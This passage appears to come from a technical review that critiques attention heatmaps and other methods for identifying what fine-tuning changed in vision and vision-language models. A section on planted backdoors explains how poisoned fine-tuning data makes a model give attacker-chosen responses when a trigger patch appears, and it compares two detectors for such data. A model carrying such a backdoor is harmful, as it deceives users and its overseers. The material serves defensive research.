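Here h_j is OpenVLA's vector for patch j in layer 16 of its language model, z_j is the teacher's vector for the same patch, and k is the number of patches. P is a fixed network that gives the two vectors the same length. With λ = 0.2, raising the average similarity from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.04.

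OpenVLA's maps were focused on the object after training with this loss and diffuse after training without it. Both versions had the same starting point, data and settings, so the comparison is fair. However, "restored" is too strong, because no map shows OpenVLA's attention before this fine-tuning. The sharper maps may also be a fairly direct product of the loss, which changes the patch vectors in layer 16. Later layers compute their attention from those vectors, and the maps come from layers 14 to 24.

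A separate test of what the models recognise includes the real parent. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on whichever board matched an instruction, such as the one with a yield sign. PrismaticVLM saw a still image of the same scene and had to say whether the board was there and where. The success rates were:

| What the board shows | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
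| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Public-information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather symbol | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |

This is better evidence of damage than the maps, although answering a question and moving a carrot are different tasks. It also shows that the alignment loss repaired little of the damage, since scores improved for colours, shapes and public-information signs but not for the other five kinds of board. Someone who saw only the heatmaps would probably expect a much fuller recovery.

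The loss made the robot more reliable. Its average success rate rose from 53% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% with altered textures and backgrounds, and from 33% to 39% with altered positions. Applying the loss to early or late layers instead of middle ones worked less well, with success rates of 51% and 54% on unfamiliar objects and instructions. The maps suggest that the robot may have improved because it attends better to the right object. Kachaev and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, hiding the highlighted regions.

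### A distance that can be negative

*Vision-SR1* is a training method in which a vision-language model first describes an image, then reasons about it and answers a question. The model gets one reward for a correct answer and another if it can answer correctly again from its description alone. Li and colleagues report that after this training, attention to the image rose in layers 0 to 7, most in layer 6 (10.2%), and in layers 14 to 27, most in layer 20 (9.2%), but fell in layers 8 to 13.

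The paper describes sampling 1,000 images but then averaging over "all 50 samples". It gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much the uncertain sample size matters.

The measure is also unclear. The paper says it compares attention weights by L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Such a distance can't be negative, so it can't show a fall in the middle layers. Suppose two image tokens have weights of 0.10 and 0.10 before training and 0.20 and 0 afterwards. Depending on what the researchers computed, the result could be:

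- an L2 distance of 0.14, with no direction
- a 41% increase, if they compared the lengths of the two weight vectors
- no change, if they compared the total attention on the image

Only an increase in the total attention on the image would support the paper's claim that the model devotes more attention to it. Comparing the lengths of the attention vectors could show a large increase just because attention became more concentrated.

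It is also unclear whether the layers belong to the image encoder or the language model. The caption refers to the ViT, which is the image encoder. But nearly all the tokens in an image encoder come from the image, so their total share of attention is always close to 100% and can't rise by 10%. In the language model, attention is divided between image and text tokens, and the paper associates the later layers with generating output. If the graph measures total attention, the language model therefore seems more likely. The paper describes training three models but doesn't identify the one in the graph.

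Li and colleagues also trained the same models on the same 47,000 examples with a reward for correct answers only, but they left these versions out of the attention measurements. Comparing attention in the two versions could show whether the reward for good descriptions caused the change. This matters because the answer reward alone produced most of the improvement on ViLP, the benchmark that supplied the images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 51.3% with the answer reward alone, and to 52.6% with both rewards.

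The paper's behavioural evidence that the model relies more on the image is also weak. This evidence is the rate at which a model answers correctly even though its description doesn't contain enough information to answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports average rates of 9.8% with the description reward and 10.1% without it, but the plain average of the seven benchmark rates is 8.7% in both cases. Vision-SR1 improved average accuracy from 50.7% to 52.2%, but the attention graph does little to explain why.

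### Reading mechanisms off stripes

Vompa and colleagues studied Bongard problems, in which a model sees six images that follow a rule and six that break it, and must decide whether a new image follows the rule. They trained LoRA adapters either with next-word prediction alone or with an added contrastive loss that pulls the new image's final vectors toward the average of its correct group and away from the other group.

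The paper's maps show a whole attention matrix instead of a heatmap over an image. Each row is a token that attends, and each column is a token being attended to. After ordinary training, Gemma's maps looked much the same as before, but with the contrastive loss, bright vertical stripes appeared in the final layers. The paper interprets each stripe as a targeted "read" operation that lets the model compare images.

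A vertical stripe shows only that many tokens attend to the same token. An attention sink would look the same, so to identify a "read" operation, one has to check what that token contributes or what happens without it. The stripes also weren't necessary for accuracy, since Gemma scored 84.2% on the dataset of human actions with either form of training, up from 56.5%.

The stripes coincide with a change in Gemma's final vectors. On the same dataset, a simple classifier using these vectors scored 50.0% (chance) after ordinary training and 83.2% after contrastive training. According to the paper, the maps explain how the contrastive loss repaired these vectors. But according to a footnote, newer versions of the software library remove the original collapse to 50%. The maps may therefore explain the repair of a problem caused partly by the software.

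The maps can also fail to show important changes. On the other dataset, ordinary training raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.0% to 92.4% without visibly changing its attention. For Pixtral, the maps after the two kinds of training were nearly identical, which Vompa and colleagues take to show that both activate the same mechanism. Yet the contrastive loss roughly halved Pixtral's accuracy at choosing the right image for a caption on the Winoground test, from 24.8% to 12.3% after training on human actions and from 19.8% to 8.5% after training on the other dataset. A numerical comparison might have found differences in attention that were too small to see.

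An experiment on Phi gives clearer evidence of where the useful change occurred. Accuracy was 92.4% with LoRA only in the language model and 92.2% with LoRA in both the language model and the image encoder, so Phi could learn the task without any change to its encoder.

### Influential heads and selected photographs

Zalcher and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from, and chose attention heads by their effect on predictions. Their model, PerceptCLIP, adds LoRA to the query, key and value matrices of CLIP's image encoder, along with a small network that makes the predictions. They trained versions of it to predict the emotion a photograph evokes, how memorable it is, or its perceived quality.

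To find influential heads, the researchers replaced the CLS token's attention in one head with equal weights and measured the average change in the prediction over many images. For the most influential heads, they picked the images whose predictions changed most and plotted the difference between the attention maps of the fine-tuned and original models. Attention had shifted toward blood in a photograph that the model classified as frightening, and toward fire in one that it classified as evoking anger.

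This intervention is good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses these heads' attention, but it doesn't test the effect of the shift. Suppose a head gives the patches with blood 40% of its attention before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards. Spreading its attention evenly removes almost all of this focus, so the prediction may change a lot even if the increase from 40% to 50% made no difference. A direct test would put the original attention weights back into the fine-tuned model and leave everything else unchanged.

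Because the researchers chose photographs with unusually large effects, the examples also don't show how often attention moves to something meaningful.

The paper's comparison of training methods suggests that the shift matters little for recognising emotions. With CLIP frozen, so that its attention couldn't change, a new prediction network identified the correct emotion out of eight in 84.5% of images. With LoRA, accuracy was 85.3%. Fine-tuning the encoder helped more with memorability, where the rank correlation with human results rose from 0.691 to 0.741. The memorability maps, which highlight details such as smoking chimneys, could therefore reflect a more important change, but the paper doesn't test this either.

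### Attention as a detector of planted backdoors

Backdoors allow a more exact test of attention as a detector. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from tampered, or "poisoned", fine-tuning data. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then gives a response the attacker chose. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which examples are poisoned, so they can count detections and false alarms.

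Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, present a detector called Believe Your Eyes. It looks for "attention collapse", in which attention concentrates on a trigger patch instead of the content relevant to the question. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data, then run it on every example in that data.
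2. For each example and layer, average the heads' attention from the first answer token to the image tokens, and compute the entropy.
3. Fit two bell curves to each layer's entropies, and keep the layer if the curves are far enough apart.
4. Average each example's entropy over the remaining layers, fit two curves again, and flag the examples in the lower-entropy group.

For step 3, the distance between curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ is

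|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and must be at least 2. If the means are 5.0 and 3.5 nats and both standard deviations are 0.5, the result is 1.5/0.71, or about 2.1, so the method keeps the layer.

Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the examples in four datasets and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on them. The detector caught 80% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, was 92.4% to 99.9%, which implies that it wrongly flagged at most 0.9% of the clean examples. Removing the flagged science questions and retraining LLaVA reduced the trigger's success rate on test inputs from 97.3% to 0.05%.

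### How attention divides among instructions, image and question

Tri-component attention profiling (*TCAP*; Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) adds up each head's attention from the first answer token to the system instructions, the image and the user's question separately. An ordinary heatmap leaves out these totals. Suppose a head normally divides its attention 60%, 25% and 15% among the three, but a poisoned example changes this to 20%, 65% and 15%. If the pattern of attention within the image stays the same, a heatmap rescaled to full brightness looks the same in both cases.

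TCAP focuses on the share of attention given to the system instructions, because their text is the same in every example. It finds heads in the later layers where this share separates a small group of examples from the rest. Each head then votes on every example, and a statistical model combines the votes according to each head's estimated reliability.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on science questions with a trigger patch in 10% of the examples. The detection rates are the reported recall, and the false-alarm rates follow from recall, precision and the share of poisoned examples.

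| Model | Believe Your Eyes: detected | Believe Your Eyes: false alarms | TCAP: detected | TCAP: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 96.1% | 0.04% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 7.4% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.9% | 65.3% | 95.7% | 0.3% |

On LLaVA-NeXT, Believe Your Eyes flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught almost every poisoned example but also flagged about two-thirds of the clean ones. These results come from a paper that proposes a rival method, but its result for InternVL2.5 is close to the original paper's, which makes a faulty reimplementation less likely. The results suggest that newer models don't necessarily concentrate their attention on a trigger patch. Low entropy is therefore not a sign of a trigger in every model, even for the kind of trigger the method was designed to find.

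Across five kinds of visual trigger and the same three models, TCAP detected between 70% and 100% of the poisoned examples, with false-alarm rates of at most 1.4%. Choosing the right heads was essential because averaging all the heads in each layer could hide the signal almost completely. For one kind of trigger, averaging lowered the F1 score from 98 to 43 on InternVL2.5 and from 95 to 15 on Qwen3-VL.

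The paper's explanation of the signal is less certain than its detection rates. It proposes that some heads attend less to the system instructions, which helps bypass safety limits, while others attend more, which helps keep the output coherent. But the input it counts as instructions includes special tokens, which often act as attention sinks. A change in the share of attention this input receives might therefore mean only that a head attends more or less to a sink. The detector can be used without resolving this ambiguity, but it matters for any claim about how the backdoor works.

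### Comparing inputs instead of models

Both detectors look for unusual examples within one fine-tuned model. They don't compare it with the base model, so their success doesn't show that before-and-after maps can reveal an unknown change.

The detectors work only if the poisoned examples form a separate group in the data, and many effects of fine-tuning don't produce such a group. For example, if a medical model learned to rely on the border of every scan instead of the lesion, all the scans would be affected and none would stand out.

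False alarms also matter more when the examples of interest are rare. TCAP's results on Qwen3-VL correspond to 97% precision when 10% of the examples are poisoned. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would fall to about 24% if only 0.1% were poisoned, so roughly three of every four flagged examples would be clean.

Another problem with before-and-after comparisons is that the probe images may not contain the trigger. In the study by Rong and colleagues, LLaVA answered 91.7% of ordinary science questions correctly after training on the poisoned data, and 89.6% after they removed the flagged examples and retrained it. The backdoor had no obvious effect on ordinary questions, and maps of ordinary images could easily fail to show it too.

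## Other ways to find what fine-tuning changed

Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can expose the backdoor without an attention map by adding the trigger to an ordinary image and checking whether the model's answer changes. Many other claims about fine-tuning can be tested just as directly. Hiding part of an image shows what each model relies on. Swapping attention patterns between models separates the effect of the patterns from the effect of the content they carry, and comparing internal vectors can suggest which concepts changed or what the training data was about.

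### Did the model's reliance on a region change?

A paired intervention doesn't rely on attention maps. It hides the same region of an image from the base and fine-tuned models and compares how much the same output changes. If hiding the background lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.05 in the base model and by 0.40 in the fine-tuned one, then fine-tuning increased reliance on the background by 0.35 on this measure.

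Part of such a rise may occur because the fine-tuned model is more sensitive to the hiding of any patches. If hiding the same number of random patches lowers the probability by 0.03 in the base model and 0.20 in the fine-tuned one, then 0.17 of the rise occurs whichever patches are hidden, and only the remaining 0.18 is specific to the background.

The scale used to measure a fall in probability also matters, because a fine-tuned model is usually more confident on its own task. Falls from 0.999 to 0.949 and from 0.60 to 0.55 are both 0.05, but in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the first is about 4.0 and the second about 0.2, so it is worth reporting both scales. The base model also needs a way to produce the output: CLIP can use text descriptions of the classes, but DINOv2 needs a classifier trained on its frozen vectors.

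Kibria and Lafond used a similar design when they masked image patches for two differently trained bird classifiers. They filled the gaps with the median pixel value of the training set, which is less extreme than black. But they masked the patches that each model's own rollout map ranked highest, so the comparison mixed differences between the models with differences between the maps. Their dataset includes an outline of every bird, so they could have tested their claim about reliance on the background directly by hiding everything outside the outline from both models.

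Another method is to replace the background instead of blanking it out. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) compared a frozen DINOv2 encoder with one fine-tuned to recognise bird species. The fine-tuned model was about 2% more accurate than the frozen one on ordinary photographs, but less accurate on Waterbird200, where birds are pasted onto different backgrounds. The paper attributes this to overfitting to background cues, but pasted birds may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as visible edges. Another of the paper's measures compares accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and from a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the effect of the edges should largely cancel.

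Choosing the region automatically is riskier than outlining it by hand. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) splits an image's patches into two clusters and compares each with a general description such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, two test sets with misleading backgrounds, the background patches can match the description better than the object does. A script that treats the better match as the object would then hide the object instead of the background.

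A study should also report the effect in each model, not just the difference. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in a chest X-ray model that attends to annotations in the corners of the scans. The head did so in 61.5% of images before fine-tuning and 62.5% after full fine-tuning. If hiding the corners lowered the probability of a diagnosis by 0.30 in both models, the change in reliance would be zero, but a hospital should not use either model.

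### Did the attention pattern change, or the content it carries?

A model's behaviour can change because its tokens collect information from different places or because the information itself is different. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, separated the two by giving a new model a pretrained model's attention patterns but none of its features. Their teacher was a Large vision transformer pretrained with masked autoencoding, and they trained students in two ways:

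- In attention copy, the student starts from random weights and uses the teacher's attention matrices in every layer and head. It learns everything else, including the value matrices and MLP blocks. The teacher has to keep running alongside it, even after training.
- In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention, and an extra loss rewards it for matching the teacher's. After training, it runs alone.

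| Accuracy (%) | From scratch | Attention copy | Attention distillation | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same kind) | 72.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 32.0 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and similar) | 51.9 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| iNaturalist 2017 (plants and animals) | 49.7 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 75.9 |

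On ImageNet, copying closed 78% of the gap between training from scratch and full fine-tuning, and distillation closed all of it. Copying from a teacher with random weights gave only 72.7%, so the benefit comes from what the teacher had learned. Measured by CKA, the students' features differed from the fine-tuned model's about as much as the features of a model trained from scratch did.

When Li and colleagues copied attention from the fine-tuned model instead of the pretrained one, accuracy rose only from 85.1% to 85.6%, so most of the useful attention pattern for this task existed before fine-tuning.

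Distilling attention patterns matched fine-tuning on ImageNet but scored 0.5 to 2.8 points lower on four sets of unfamiliar images. It was 6.6 points behind on iNaturalist, where the students' training images differed from the teacher's. The pretrained features evidently contribute something beyond the attention patterns.

The result also depends on the teacher more than the paper suggests. The paper reports that copying achieves most of the benefit for each pretraining method, but copying from a Large model pretrained with MoCo-v3 gave 82.5%, below the 83.0% from training from scratch. Copying also did slightly worse than training from scratch for a Base-size model pretrained with masked autoencoding (82.0% compared with 82.5%).

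With the right teacher, attention patterns have a large causal effect on what a model can learn, but this doesn't make heatmaps faithful explanations. The student receives 384 attention matrices, about 10 million numbers per image, while a heatmap shows 196 weights or averages. More importantly, a copying student has exactly the same attention maps as its teacher for every image, although the teacher learned to reconstruct hidden pixels and the student classifies objects. Because two models with the same map can have such different outputs, the map alone can't explain either output.

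Retraining a model takes too much compute for most comparisons, but one can transfer attention between two existing models by running the base model on an image and substituting its attention matrices for those of the fine-tuned model. Suppose the base model is 60% accurate and the fine-tuned one 90%. If the fine-tuned model is still 85% accurate with the base model's attention, only about 5 of the 30 points gained depend on the new attention patterns. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have adapted the features and the patterns to each other, so that neither works well alone.

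### Which concepts changed?

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, describe the changes in a vision-language model with concept shift vectors. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a word, such as "bus", and collect images for which the model uses it in a caption.
2. Save the base model's vector for that word in one layer, and sort the vectors into 20 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a "concept".
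3. Label each concept with the images that activate it most and the words that the model's output layer associates with it.
4. Run the fine-tuned model on the same images and average the change in the vectors of each cluster.

The shift of a cluster is the average of b_m − a_m over its images, where a_m and b_m are the vectors for image m before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a cluster contains two images, whose vectors move from (1.0, 0) to (1.5, 1.0) and from (0.8, 0.2) to (1.1, 1.0). The changes are (0.5, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.8), so the shift is their average, (0.4, 0.9).

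Separate versions of LLaVA were fine-tuned on data about places, colours or sentiments. After training on places, the concepts for "bus" included new words such as "District" and "Crossing". Some concepts changed only slightly, while others changed completely. Adding the shift to a base concept usually brought its words closer to those of the matching fine-tuned concept, but recovery was only partial. In the model trained on colours, recovery was better for clusters whose images had moved in more similar directions (a correlation of 0.65).

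The recovery is less surprising given that the centre of a cluster is the average of its vectors, so adding the average change gives the average of the fine-tuned model's vectors for the same images. In the example, the centre moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.3, 1.0), the mean of the two new vectors. The test therefore mostly measures whether the fine-tuned model still groups the images as the base model did. Khayatan and colleagues also point out that the method assumes each concept lies along a straight direction, which is not true of all features. The vectors belong to words in the language model, so they don't show which patches the model used.

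PatchSAE, the sparse autoencoder that Lim and colleagues trained on CLIP's second-to-last layer, links concepts to image patches. It doesn't capture everything in that layer, since replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%. But its features do affect the output. Removing the features most active for each class greatly reduced accuracy, while removing a few random ones had little effect.

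The clearest case of features staying the same after adaptation with MaPLe came from a set of flower photographs. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy on half of its classes rose from 56.3% to 88.1%, while each class kept an average of 10.81 highly active features, lost 0.01 and gained 0.01. One likely reason is that MaPLe also adds trainable tokens to CLIP's text encoder, so the class descriptions can move closer to the right images even if the image encoder hardly changes.

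If fine-tuning updates the weights, the base model's autoencoder may no longer fit, as happened to Morelli and colleagues. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) adapt the autoencoder by taking one trained on a base language model and training it further on the vision-language model built from that base. Each feature keeps its number, so they can measure the angle between its old and new directions.

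The MMDiff method selects features that respond to images and are among the 25% that turned most during fine-tuning. In LLaVA-MORE, it selected about 5% of all features, the same share that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) had reported in an earlier case study. This percentage doesn't measure how much training changed the model, because a quarter of the features always count as having turned most, however little they turned.

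In a more informative experiment, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten feature directions from the versions of PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning, then tested both on questions about spatial relations. The average loss of accuracy grew from 3.2 percentage points before tuning to 12.3 after. Removing random features from the tuned model lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 points. But they had chosen the ten features for their large effects in the tuned model, which exaggerates the increase. Choosing the features on one set of questions and measuring their effects on another would reduce this bias.

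Crosscoders, which train one autoencoder on two models at once, are another option. However, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the standard version is biased against features that exist in only one model. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing versions are also not sensitive enough to find subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning. Finding no new features with a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

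### What was the model trained on?

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the subject of unknown training data by comparing a model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning. Almost all of their evidence comes from language models.

One method is to run the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, average the difference between their vectors in a middle layer. Researchers can then translate these averages into words, and also add them to the fine-tuned model's vectors while it writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation gave words such as "culinary", and adding the averages made the model write about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

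An AI agent that was given these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting to something all the training examples share. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's vectors that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's values. The model became worse at predicting its training texts and, in two of three cases, better at predicting other texts.

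This explanation also suggests that the method will fail when the training text isn't focused on one subject. When the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as training text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

The paper tests vision-language models once, using three versions of Qwen2.5-VL trained on bimedical, food or satellite images. The trace was almost absent, although an agent that saw the differences and asked no questions still did better than one that asked 50 questions without seeing them. The agents could send only text, which is a serious limitation with models trained to interpret images. An image encoder alone has no vocabulary, so the step that translates differences into words would need a replacement.

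### Which method to use first

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired intervention | Outputs of both models | At least two runs per image and model, plus controls | Redundant evidence or an unnatural fill can distort the result |
| Attention transfer | Teacher's weights and training data for the task | Training a whole model | The teacher's patterns may not suit the new images |
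| Attention exchange | Weights of both models | Running both models on each image | Features and patterns may depend on each other |
| Concept shift vectors | Weights of both models | Running both models on the same images, then clustering | Concepts may not lie along straight directions |
| PatchSAE | Internal vectors of both models | Training one large autoencoder | Large weight changes can make its reconstructions unreliable |
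| MMDiff | Weights of both models and an autoencoder for the base model | Further training on 50,000 pairs of images and questions | The models must share an architecture, and selection can exaggerate effects |
| Activation differences | Weights of both models, but no training data | Running both models on 10,000 texts | Mixed or broad training data can hide the trace |

The paired intervention should come first when someone suspects a particular region, because it tests reliance directly and needs the least access. Otherwise, the training data is the best place to look for a candidate. For example, if most of the malignant lesions in a set of photographs have a ruler beside them, the ruler is an obvious thing to hide. When the training data of a language model or vision-language model is unknown, activation differences may suggest a subject to test with prompts or images.

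Exchanging attention and comparing features are more useful after an intervention has shown that behaviour changed, to find out how it changed. Like a hidden-state probe, a comparison of features can find information that the output doesn't use. Removing the changed features from both models tests whether the output depends on them.

Attention maps can help in choosing which regions to hide. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) ranked patches by rollout and hid the highest-ranked ones from a fine-tuned model. The effect on accuracy is informative even if rollout ranked the patches badly, because it comes from the masking, not from the map.

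When two models are compared, the regions to hide should come from both maps, because choosing only regions that are bright in the fine-tuned model's map biases the comparison towards finding that reliance on them increased. Suppose the base model's map of a bird is brightest on the head and the fine-tuned model's on the tail. Each region should then be hidden from both models. If hiding the head lowers the probability of the correct species by 0.30 in the base model but 0.10 in the fine-tuned one, and hiding the tail lowers it by 0.05 in the base model but 0.35 in the fine-tuned one, reliance moved from the head to the tail. If hiding each region has about the same effect in both models, the maps changed but reliance on these regions didn't.
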